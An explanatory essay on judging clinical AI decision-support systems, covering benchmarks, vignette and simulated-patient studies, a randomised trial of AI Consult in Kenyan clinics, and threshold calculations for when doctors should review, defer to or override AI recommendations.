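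The first version of the study covered 31 models. The best five, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, made between 11.8 and 14.6 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst two made about 40. Some cases contained several errors, so the share of cases with at least one severe error was lower, from about 9% to 22%. Roughly three quarters of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser who only offers reassurance. It made 29 severe errors, fewer than the worst models, but in more of the cases.

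Ten specialists in internal medicine also answered 30 of the cases, using their usual references but no AI. On a safety score that weights errors by severity, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than these doctors, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between a model and a doctor. The doctors were generalists, and the questions were ones that other generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist. The result suggests that a good model could help the doctor who is asking, but it does not show that the model could replace the specialist.

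A 2026 version adds ten variants of each case, for 1,100 tasks in total, and tests newer models. Severe errors now appear in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing, which was about 29% in the first version. Doing nothing cannot have become more dangerous, so the scoring must have changed, and comparing the two sets of figures directly does not show how much models have improved.

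Wu and colleagues describe their figures as indicators for a selected set of cases, so 2.9% is not the rate at which patients would be harmed. A doctor might well add a missing step herself, and the grader is strict, often marking an action as missing when the answer only implies it. The cases are mostly puzzling problems in outpatients who are not acutely ill, so a good score is weak evidence that the system would give good advice for a patient with sepsis.

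Rankings on a single benchmark are an even less reliable guide to buying. In the 2026 version of one benchmark, several products built for clinicians, which search the medical literature before answering, did better than general-purpose models. Phull, Doximity's chief medical officer, announces in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (2026) that one such product, Doximity Ask, outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. But Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026) reports that two other clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, did worse than three general-purpose models on three benchmarks, one of which consisted of 500 exam questions.

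The two findings can both be true because the products and tests differ. In the first version of NOHARM, models' safety scores had no statistically significant correlation with their scores on a benchmark of medical exam questions. Safety scores did correlate with scores on two general benchmarks, but those accounted for only about 40% of the differences in safety scores between models. A hospital that wants safe treatment plans should therefore give little weight to even a high exam score.

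Developers can also train a model on the test. The study team released 30% of the cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. To see what cheating would look like, they built two systems that had access to the public answers. Both performed almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the study showed that pattern. Hidden cases make this kind of cheating easier to detect, which is a good reason to prefer a benchmark that has them.

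### Written cases and simulated patients

Vignette studies add a direct comparison with doctors, usually on a handful of cases. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, doctors with GPT-4 earned 43.0% of the available points and doctors without it earned 35.7%. GPT-4 alone earned 43.7%, so working with a doctor did not measurably improve its score, and the investigators suggest that LLMs might handle some decisions independently. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the advantage of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

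That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because later models did far better on the same cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the five vignettes to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Its median score was 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for doctors using conventional resources. The doctors' scores came from the earlier trial. In the version that *Science* published in 2026, the model's score was 89%, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*.

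The model outscored doctors by about 50 points, but the scoring gave no penalty for wrong suggestions. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this scoring rewards a model for listing everything, since points add up across 22 items and a doctor's focused answer cannot cover as many of them. This is a strong objection to the size of the gap, but it is less convincing as an explanation for all of it, because GPT-4 also writes long answers and scored less than half as much as the model. On NOHARM, which does count harmful suggestions, the best model also outscored doctors, but by about 10 points. The two scales are different, so this comparison is only a rough check.

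Headlines about such studies often confuse diagnosis with treatment. The *Science* paper also included real emergency patients, but Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* quotes the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro pointing out that the task there was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to manage the patient. A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 did not test the choice of treatment either. Its system diagnosed very hard simulated cases correctly 83% of the time, an impressive result against 36% for generalist doctors.

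Two studies that *Nature* published in June 2026 come closer to evaluating treatment decisions. One tested AMIE, a conversational system from Google that could consult clinical guidelines and lists of drugs, on 100 scenarios in which an actor playing a patient returned for several visits. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit were appropriate overall, compared with 72% of 21 primary care doctors' plans. A summary from Nature Asia (2026) adds that AMIE's treatments and tests were more precise than the doctors' and that it outperformed them on difficult questions about medication.

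Following a patient over several visits is an advance, since treatment often means trying something and adjusting it. But the doctors had to use an unfamiliar text chat and could not review a patient's chart as they normally would, which probably lowered their scores. Because actors played the patients, the study also could not show whether a wrong drug would have made a patient worse. AMIE's developers say it needs more work before it is ready for clinical care.

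The other *Nature* study tested MIRA, a system that works inside electronic health records, on 574 past emergency cases. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* again leads with diagnosis, for which MIRA's accuracy was nearly 88% and doctors' was 78%. The commentary in *Nature Medicine* also gives a figure closer to management. On the 311 cases that doctors also attempted, MIRA requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, which was more than the doctors' 38.3% but still missed almost half. The simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which hospital staff write once they have largely worked out what was wrong, so MIRA may have had better information than an emergency doctor gets.

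Most of these studies score the model alone, but in a hospital that buys a system, doctors will be using it. In a randomised experiment in the 2026 version of NOHARM, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI assistance improved the plans, but many doctors made little use of it and left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4 as they used it. A model's score is therefore a poor predictor of how well its users will do.

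### Comparing advice with real visits

One way to test a system on real patients instead of invented ones is to compare its advice with their doctors' decisions. Zeltzer and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of virtual urgent care at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. Patients there answer questions in a chat run by software from the company K Health, and the software then gives the doctor suggested prescriptions, tests and referrals. The study covered 461 visits by adults with common complaints, such as respiratory or urinary symptoms. Reviewing doctors rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the treating doctors' decisions optimal in 67%.

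The software gives a recommendation only when its confidence is high enough, and the study included only visits in which it gave one. This rule is sensible because it warns doctors when the software is unsure, which they need to know to be justified in relying on it. However, the 77% covers only the cases that met the confidence threshold. A buyer should ask how often the software gives no recommendation, since a system could raise its score by withholding advice on more patients.

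The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the software, and they judged from written records. If a patient told the doctor on the call that an antibiotic had made her ill last year and the doctor did not write it down, a good decision to avoid that drug would have looked like a mistake. Nobody knows whether the treating doctors had read the software's advice before deciding. As in the vignette studies, a rating of "optimal" shows that other doctors approved of a decision, not that the patient recovered faster.

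### A trial in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a 2025 trial that followed patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who train for three years and see patients on their own, provide much of the primary care in Kenya. The software, AI Consult, used the LLM GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal, which the officer could ignore.

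Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would have sent the child home on any other day, and she credits AI Consult with helping her catch the problem. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. This is an example of how the software can help, but we can't tell from one case how often it helps or how often it distracts an officer from something more important.

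The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who saw the software's advice for one patient might apply it to the next. In this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, each officer's patients form a cluster. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of family doctors who did not know which officers had the software judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis.

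Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the software. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), meaning lower odds of failure with the software.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups' patients came from the clinics in different proportions. Chance had distributed the officers unevenly, so the Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If clinics like Zimmerman see sicker patients, this is confounding again, and the raw comparison makes the software look worse than it is.

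| | Treatment failures without AI | Treatment failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

Patients in the AI group do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them attended the clinic with sicker patients. In the real trial, too, the adjusted figure is the better guide because it mostly compares patients at the same clinic.

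Even so, the result is weak evidence of a benefit, since the interval includes 1. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and the result makes an effect that large unlikely. Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare to compare usefully, affecting 17 patients in the group without AI and 14 in the group with it. The researchers report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

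Other results look better for the software. When the panel reviewed records from 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high in the AI group (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. But the two groups did not differ detectably in the correct use of antibiotics for fever or in starting treatment for high blood pressure.

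The software let officers copy parts of its advice into the notes that the panel rated, so some of the improvement in the plans may have been in what officers wrote rather than in the care they gave. Agweyu and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, in which a nearly identical tool reduced diagnostic and treatment errors. Together, the two studies give good reason not to treat a lower error count as proof that patients are better off.

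The panel also examined 1,000 visits in which the software had shown a red signal, meaning that it had detected a serious problem.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Red alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 (49.4%) |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 (42.4%) |
| Neutral | 40 (4.0%) |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 (3.1%) |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 (1.1%) |

About 92% of the advice was at least mostly sound, and 4.2% was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of visits. Since officers rejected all of the advice in only 232 visits, they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of the 716 visits with unjustified decisions. Most of the advice was good, so the panel probably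 thought that many of these officers should have followed more of it.

This may be one reason the trial found so little effect on patients, since advice can't help them when officers don't follow it. But urging officers to comply would also be risky, as shown by experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice. The review also covers only red signals, so it doesn't measure how often the software showed green when something was wrong. Benchmark results suggest that omissions are the more common kind of severe error.

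Trials like this are still rare. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other recent randomised trials, both of chatbots, one of which was meant to ease the move from primary to specialist care. For most products on sale, a hospital will have to decide using benchmarks, vignettes and perhaps a comparison with past visits.

### Questions to ask about any system

A trial's results apply best to patients like those it studied. The Kenyan trial included 9,347 patients in its main analysis, only 136 of whom were over 55, and excluded anyone who needed emergency care on arrival. Its results are useful to a clinic that mostly treats young adults with infections, but they provide almost no evidence about an 80-year-old who takes eight drugs.

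The value of a system also depends on what it would replace. NOHARM's comparison with doing nothing is relevant to a patient who would wait months for a specialist, but not to one whose hospital has a specialist available. Penda Health already audits its officers' work and gives them regular feedback, so the same software might help more at a clinic that does neither, or less if officers there were too busy to read its output.

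A buyer should check exactly what the researchers measured, because the name of an outcome can cover several different things. "Treatment failure" in the Kenyan trial included deaths and emergency visits, which matter to any patient, but also prescriptions that the panel considered inappropriate. A system that made prescriptions more conventional could improve that figure without making anyone healthier. The buyer should therefore ask for separate results for each component, and for the number of patients each result is based on.

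A hospital should also ask which version of the system produced the evidence, what the company has changed since, and who tested the changes. AI Consult, for example, ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, with particular instructions about Kenyan guidelines and about when to show red, and the results appeared in 2026. A newer model might well do better, but changing the model or its instructions can also introduce new errors. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the product was outside its remit. If nobody has tested the changes, the hospital can at least run the new version on some of its own past cases before clinicians see the advice.

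A buyer should also ask who paid for a study and whether its investigators have financial ties to the companies involved. The Gates Foundation funded the Kenyan trial, and OpenAI gave Penda Health computing credits and technical help but did not help design or analyse the study. Two of the investigators hold stock options in Penda Health. K Health funded the Cedars-Sinai study of its own software. Several leaders of the NOHARM project report consulting work for Google, whose models it ranks. Such ties affect how much checking a result needs, but they don't make it false, and the Kenyan team published a disappointing main result despite its ties. A hospital can rely more readily on a favourable finding if the investigators registered their main outcome in advance and outsiders can examine the data, and less readily if the only source is the company's own announcement.

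## Setting how far to defer by what an error would cost

Even a system supported by good evidence will be wrong about some patients, and some of its mistakes will do far more harm than others. An unnecessary operation may leave a patient permanently without a kidney, whereas someone prescribed a blood pressure tablet they don't need can stop taking it. How closely a doctor should check a recommendation therefore depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formula for a similar decision, how sure a doctor should be that a patient has a disease before treating it.

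### The treatment threshold

Suppose a woman may have a blood clot in her lung, and no further test is available. An anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from forming or growing, would help her if she has one. If she doesn't, it would expose her to a risk of bleeding for nothing. Let P be the probability that she has a clot. On average, treatment gains P × benefit and costs (1 − P) × harm, so it is worthwhile when:

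P > harm / (harm + benefit)

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, calculate that if the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the woman's probability of a clot is 15%, the doctor should treat her, even though she probably doesn't have one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives examples at both extremes. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain that a lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

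A recommendation to treat implies some such threshold, even if the developers never wrote one down. Two programs could both estimate the woman's chance of a clot at 15% and still give opposite recommendations. If the developers of one assumed that the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, its threshold is 10% and it recommends treatment. If the developers of the other assumed four times, its threshold is 20% and it recommends against treatment. A doctor who sees only the word "treat" cannot tell whether the software found a high probability of disease or its developers gave little weight to the harm from bleeding.

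The right weights also differ between patients. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, work through a trial of patients who had already had a clot and had taken an anticoagulant for 6 or 12 months. Of those who then switched to a placebo, 7.1% had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those who took the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. The drug therefore prevented about 81% of new clots, but it caused bleeding in an extra 4.8% of patients. These patients all have the underlying condition, so the threshold applies to their risk of another clot without the drug:

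threshold = w × 4.8% / 0.812

Here w is how bad the patient considers a bleed compared with a clot. For a patient who thinks them equally bad, w is 1 and the threshold is 5.9%. Most patients think a bleed is about three quarters as bad, which gives 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which gives 0.3%. Suppose software correctly estimates a man's risk of another clot at 5%. Advice to continue the drug is right for him if he has typical preferences and wrong if he dreads bleeding as much as clotting, and better predictions would not change that.

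Doctors also weigh possible mistakes in ways they don't state. In the 2014 study, 41 participants, nearly all practising doctors, decided whether to treat patients in vignettes about lung clots and leukaemia. Fewer chose treatment as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the formula predicts. But the model that best matched their choices combined the formula with how much they expected to regret each kind of mistake. A doctor may therefore disagree with a program because they fear a different outcome from the one its developers had in mind.

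### When checking a recommendation pays

Pauker and Kassirer later extended their method to diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A test can mislead or injure, so it is worth doing only when the probability of disease lies in a middle range. The doctor should withhold treatment below that range and treat above it, without testing in either case. Having a doctor review software's advice is also a kind of test, which takes time and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

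*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes what looks like a dilemma. If doctors work out their own opinion on every case, the software adds little, and if they don't, they are accepting its advice blindly. But a doctor doesn't have to treat every recommendation alike. She can spend her effort where it is likely to do most good, and a short calculation shows where that is. It needs six quantities:

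- p, the chance that the recommendation is wrong
- d, the chance that the doctor catches a wrong recommendation
- f, the chance that she rejects a right one
- H, the harm of following a wrong recommendation
- L, the loss from rejecting a right one
- c, the cost of the review itself, including any delay

Review prevents harm only when the advice is wrong and the doctor notices, which on average is worth p·d·H. It does damage when the advice is right and she rejects it, which costs (1 − p)·f·L. Review therefore pays when:

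p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·L + c

H and L are both differences between the recommended treatment and what the doctor would give instead. If she replaces a wrong dose with an equally bad one, she prevents no harm.

This condition can be hard to meet, as a rough calculation shows. In the simulated intensive care ward, doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones, so the calculation uses 0.83 for d and 0.29 for f, and leaves out the burden of review. In the Kenyan trial, the panel rated 4.2% of the advice in red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The table compares that error rate with a much higher one.

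| Per 1,000 recommendations | 4.2% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that doctors stop | 35 of 42 | 166 of 200 |
| Right recommendations that doctors stop | 278 of 958 | 232 of 800 |
| Right ones stopped for each wrong one | 8.0 | 1.4 |

At the lower error rate, review is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation does at least eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one. At the higher rate, it has to do only 1.4 times as much harm. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, review is worthwhile only when more than about 26% of recommendations are wrong.

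These figures come from different settings and do not describe any real system. The doctors in the ward were intensive care specialists and trainees in London judging doses of two drugs, while the alerts went to clinical officers in Nairobi who were treating all kinds of complaints. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate how often doctors would stop an unsafe dose. If doctors caught only half of the wrong recommendations, the ratio for the Kenyan error rate would rise from 8 to about 13.

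But L may be close to zero. In sepsis, for example, a doctor who rejects a safe dose may well choose another that is just as good. She can then reject 29% of safe doses and do almost no harm, so review is worthwhile as long as it is quick. L becomes large only when the software's choices are clearly better than the doctor's. Better software therefore weakens the case for review by both lowering p and raising L.

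### Renewing a tablet, adjusting a drip and removing part of a lung

Suppose software recommends renewing a prescription for a woman whose blood pressure has been steady on the same drug for two years. A programme in Utah already lets software make this decision for some drugs. Suppose also that 10 of 1,000 such renewals are wrong, for instance because the patient's kidneys have begun to fail, and that a doctor who reviews all 1,000 catches 8 of the 10 but mistakenly refuses 20 of the others. Those 20 patients may run out of a drug they need. At two minutes each, the reviews take her about 33 hours, or roughly four hours for each mistake she catches.

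Four hours of a doctor's time could do more good elsewhere, particularly if the next routine blood test would reveal most of these mistakes. But suppose the software can pick out 100 renewals that include 7 of the 10 wrong ones, perhaps by looking for old or abnormal kidney tests. If the doctor reviews only those and catches the same share of mistakes, she finds one about every 36 minutes. The sensible policy is to check the unusual renewals and approve the rest without review, provided someone has confirmed that the software can tell the two groups apart.

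The man with sepsis needs a different kind of check. A badly wrong dose could kill him, but so could an hour of low blood pressure while his doctor waits for a senior colleague. A nurse can turn the infusion down in seconds, and the monitor shows his blood pressure throughout, so the team can correct a mistake before the next recommendation four hours later. His doctor can reasonably make a modest change and watch what happens, although better blood pressure would not prove that the treatment was best for his other organs.

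Her check should be brief and focus on information the software lacks. Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* warns that the AI Clinician could recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. The system could also treat an implausible blood result as accurate when a doctor would suspect a laboratory mix-up. Because the model uses only the patient's present state, it may recommend a sudden jump in the vasopressor dose that doctors would normally avoid. Such a jump deserves more checking than a small adjustment because it could do more harm and the check takes no longer.

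Suppose that software recommends removing part of a man's lung, which is irreversible, because a nodule there is probably cancer. Suppose also that 5% of such recommendations are wrong, that a surgeon who reviews them catches half of the wrong ones but rejects 29% of the right ones, and that an unnecessary operation does 50 units of harm. Review then prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 50 = 1.25 units of harm per recommendation on average. If a rejected patient never had the operation and his cancer spread, the harm might also be 50 units. Mistaken rejections would then do 0.95 × 0.29 × 50, or about 13.8, units of harm per recommendation, so review would do far more harm than good.

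In practice, though, a surgeon who doubts the recommendation will probably order another scan in a few weeks and operate if the nodule grows. If the delay does only one unit of harm to a patient with cancer, mistaken rejections do about 0.28 units of harm on average, and review is clearly worthwhile. The operation's permanence matters because an unnecessary operation can't be undone, while a mistaken delay can still be corrected. But if the tumour is growing fast, the harm from waiting can be just as permanent, and the surgeon should then be as suspicious of advice to wait as she would normally be of advice to operate.

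The 5% was also invented. Nobody knows the true figure for most systems and operations, and a doctor who doesn't know it should assume it could be high. If surgery can wait a week, the doctor has time to be cautious.

### One mistake repeated across thousands of patients

The calculation so far covers one patient at a time, but a program gives the same bad advice to every patient with the same relevant characteristics. Suppose hospitals use a dosing program for 200,000 patients a year, and it recommends too high a dose for the 2% who have advanced kidney disease. That makes 4,000 wrong recommendations a year. If doctors stop 83% of them, 680 patients still receive too high a dose.

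Doctors working without the program might choose the wrong dose for 3% of patients, or 6,000 people. Even if no one reviewed its recommendations, the program would cause fewer mistakes in total. But all of those mistakes would affect people with kidney disease. If doctors do no worse with these patients than with others, the program would raise their chance of a wrong dose from about 3% to 100%. A second opinion from another hospital would not help if that hospital used the same program, whereas two doctors often make different mistakes.

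But a shared mistake is easier to correct. If one doctor reports the problem and the developers fix it after a month, about 333 patients receive the bad recommendation instead of 4,000. A doctor who overrides the recommendation without reporting the problem protects only her own patient. When a flaw could affect many people, H should include the harm to future patients, which makes review more valuable.

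Hospitals can get this benefit without reviewing every recommendation. In the example, a recommendation picked at random has a 2% chance of being wrong, and doctors have an 83% chance of catching the error if it is, so each check has a 1.66% chance of finding a mistake. Checking 180 recommendations gives a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake, and the program produces that many in about eight hours. For a flaw that affects one patient in 10,000, the same confidence would take about 36,000 checks. Because random checks find rare flaws so slowly, developers need to search deliberately for the lethal ones, as the AI Clinician's developers did for four kinds of hazardous dose. Checking more recommendations also won't reveal a flaw that doctors don't recognise as one.

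### Whether the doctor and the software make the same mistakes

A doctor's review can help only if the doctor is right about some of the patients the software gets wrong. Clinical work therefore falls into four zones, depending on whether the software or the doctor is more accurate and whether they make different errors.

How much the software's errors overlap with the doctor's matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the software picks the better of two treatments for 90 patients in 100, and the doctor picks it for 80.

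| How their mistakes overlap | Both right | Only software right | Only doctor right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor makes all of the software's mistakes and others | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mistakes are unrelated | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Never wrong about the same patient | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The software and the doctor are equally accurate in every row, but perfect review could add nothing in the top row, at most 8 patients in the middle row and at most 10 in the bottom row. When the software is more accurate and the doctor shares its mistakes, her overrides can only make things worse. When it is more accurate but their mistakes differ, she should normally follow it and look for the kinds of error it tends to make. When the doctor is more accurate, the decision should be hers. The software can still catch some of her mistakes if its own are different, but otherwise it offers little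 except speed.

Placing a real system in one of these zones is harder. The right zone can differ between groups of patients, and measuring the overlap requires knowing which treatment was right for each patient. Doctors seldom find that out. Software that learned from doctors' records or writing may well share their mistakes. An LLM that has read the doctor's plan may also repeat it, which makes its agreement look more independent than it is.

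### When the doctor and the software disagree

Laws and professional guidelines commonly require that doctors be able to override medical AI, but Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) complain in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that these rules don't specify when a doctor should do so. Kempt and Nagel (2021) make a fairly precise proposal in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, which considers AI as a source of second opinions about diagnosis. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see what further evidence they need. A doctor can't do this with an opaque program, so she has to either adopt a conclusion she can't defend or reject it without being able to say where it went wrong.

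Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a "rule of disagreement". If the program confirms the doctor's diagnosis, she goes ahead, and if it contradicts her, she asks another doctor. This keeps human doctors responsible for every decision and still saves hospitals a second doctor's time whenever the program agrees. Pozzi and colleagues note that the rule can extend to treatment.

In the example with unrelated mistakes, suppose that a second doctor settles all 26 disagreements. She is also right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to those of the first doctor and the software. She will choose correctly in about 21 of the disagreements, so about 93 patients in total get the better treatment, compared with 90 if the first doctor always follows the software. The rule therefore helps one more patient for about every nine consultations. But if the second doctor has the same training and habits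 as the first and always sides with her, the total falls to 80, the same as if the first doctor had worked without the software.

*Agree to disagree* (Jongsma and Sand, 2022) objects that agreement needs justifying too, because a doctor and the software may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. If both agreement and disagreement called for a second doctor's opinion, AI would slow the work down, which Jongsma and Sand consider a strong reason to reject the rule. They are right that agreement alone proves nothing, but it can be good evidence. When their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor and the software agree about 74 patients and are right about 72 of them, or 97%. When the doctor makes all of the software's mistakes, they agree about 90 and are right about 80, or 89%, which is no better than the software alone. Agreement justifies skipping the second opinion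 only if there is reason to think that the doctor and the software make different mistakes.

It also matters whether the doctor sees the program's answer before forming her own. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel warn that a doctor who does could work backwards to a diagnosis that fits it, which would make their agreement very weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. Kempt and Nagel suggest software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

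The rule is least convincing when time is short. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A well-tested program recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, but an experienced doctor prefers no drug and close monitoring, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and fears bleeding. Waiting for another doctor's opinion could delay a treatment that works only if it starts promptly. The new doctor might also propose a third plan, such as a drug that dissolves clots.

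Pozzi and colleagues argue that such a disagreement need not end in choosing one side. The program's advice might prompt the doctor to consider a short course of anticoagulant, which neither had proposed. Both could be partly right, but a compromise is not automatically safe, because a short course could expose the patient to a risk of bleeding without giving enough protection against another clot.

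It is usually more productive to find out why the doctor and the program disagree. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends treating disagreement as a reason to check the inputs, the evidence, any missing facts and the purpose the system was built for. The doctor might find that the program has an old kidney test result, or that its developers tested it on few people with a history of bleeding. Either would be a good reason to discount its advice. She should also ask what the program optimises, because one set up from an insurer's point of view may recommend a different treatment from one set up for the patient.

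In the case of the 75-year-old, the doctor and the program may agree about the risks and differ only in how much weight they give to bleeding. Another expert can't settle that difference, because the treatment threshold depends on how bad the patient considers a bleed compared with a clot, so the doctor should ask the patient. If the doctor and the program disagree about the risks, a second doctor is worth consulting when there is time. When there isn't, the doctor should lean towards her own judgment or the program's, whichever has the better record with patients like this one, and favour a step she can reverse.

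Asking an LLM whether it is sure does not replace any of this. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a test of ten models on written diagnostic cases. When asked "Are you sure?" and given no new information, the models overall changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The test concerned diagnosis, but there is no obvious reason to expect a model to do better when reconsidering a dose.

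### Whether high stakes favour the human

Many people feel that a human should decide whenever a life is at risk. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Whyte was answering an essay that Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the technology investor Vinod Khosla published in *JAMA* in August 2026. In its opening, which Khosla Ventures posted online, Emanuel and Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctor-AI teams at thinking tasks such as choosing tests and prescribing according to guidelines. If so, having humans correct the AI's errors would probably make care worse.

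The review rule shows what is wrong with the feeling Whyte appeals to. If a decision becomes ten times as serious, H and L usually both grow, because rejecting a life-saving treatment is as serious as giving a lethal one. If they grow equally, their ratio stays the same, and at the Kenyan error rate H would still have to be eight times L. High stakes don't make the doctor better at telling right advice from wrong. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human oversight works only if people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

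High stakes justify more review. Twenty minutes of a specialist's time is reasonable before removing a lung, but too much for a routine prescription renewal. A specialist with twenty minutes will probably catch more of the AI's bad advice and reject less of its good advice than a tired junior doctor with one minute. This is the best argument for human involvement in grave decisions, but it supports careful review by someone who is good at it, not merely requiring a doctor's signature.

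Emanuel and Khosla's conclusion doesn't follow from higher accuracy alone either. In the example with unrelated mistakes, the software is better than the doctor, yet a reviewer who could recognise its errors would save up to 8 patients in every 100. A team does worse than the software alone only if its members reject too much good advice for each mistake they catch. That may be common, but it depends on the people and the task.

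Total error counts can also overstate or understate how safe the software is compared with the doctor. Suppose the software makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases, 3 of them potentially lethal, while the doctor makes 20, of which 1 is potentially lethal. If a potentially lethal mistake counts as much as 20 minor ones, the software scores 7 + 60 = 67 and the doctor 19 + 20 = 39, so the doctor is safer despite making twice as many mistakes. If none of the software's mistakes were potentially lethal, it would score 10 to the doctor's 39 and be much safer.

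Overriding a machine can cause serious harm. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, which seriously injured five people after a human overrode a computerised safety system. They found little research on similar harm in medicine. This is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because a patient who gets worse after a doctor rejects good advice looks much like any other patient who gets worse. Unless the hospital records the rejected advice, nobody will know to count the case.

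## How clinicians respond to right and wrong recommendations

The value of a doctor's review of a recommendation depends on how well she can tell good advice from bad. That ability is hard to measure from ordinary hospital records because nobody knows for certain which advice was right. Researchers therefore write the recommendations themselves, make some wrong on purpose, and count what clinicians do with each kind. In one such experiment, intensive care doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses. In another, doctors watched 60 patients either take or go without an ineffective drug and still concluded that it worked.

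### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is how often clinicians accept advice, but this rate alone may not show how well they tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and a doctor accepts 80, she may have accepted all the right ones and none of the wrong ones. Or she may have accepted four out of five of each kind, as she would on average by picking at random, and so followed 16 wrong recommendations and rejected 16 right ones.

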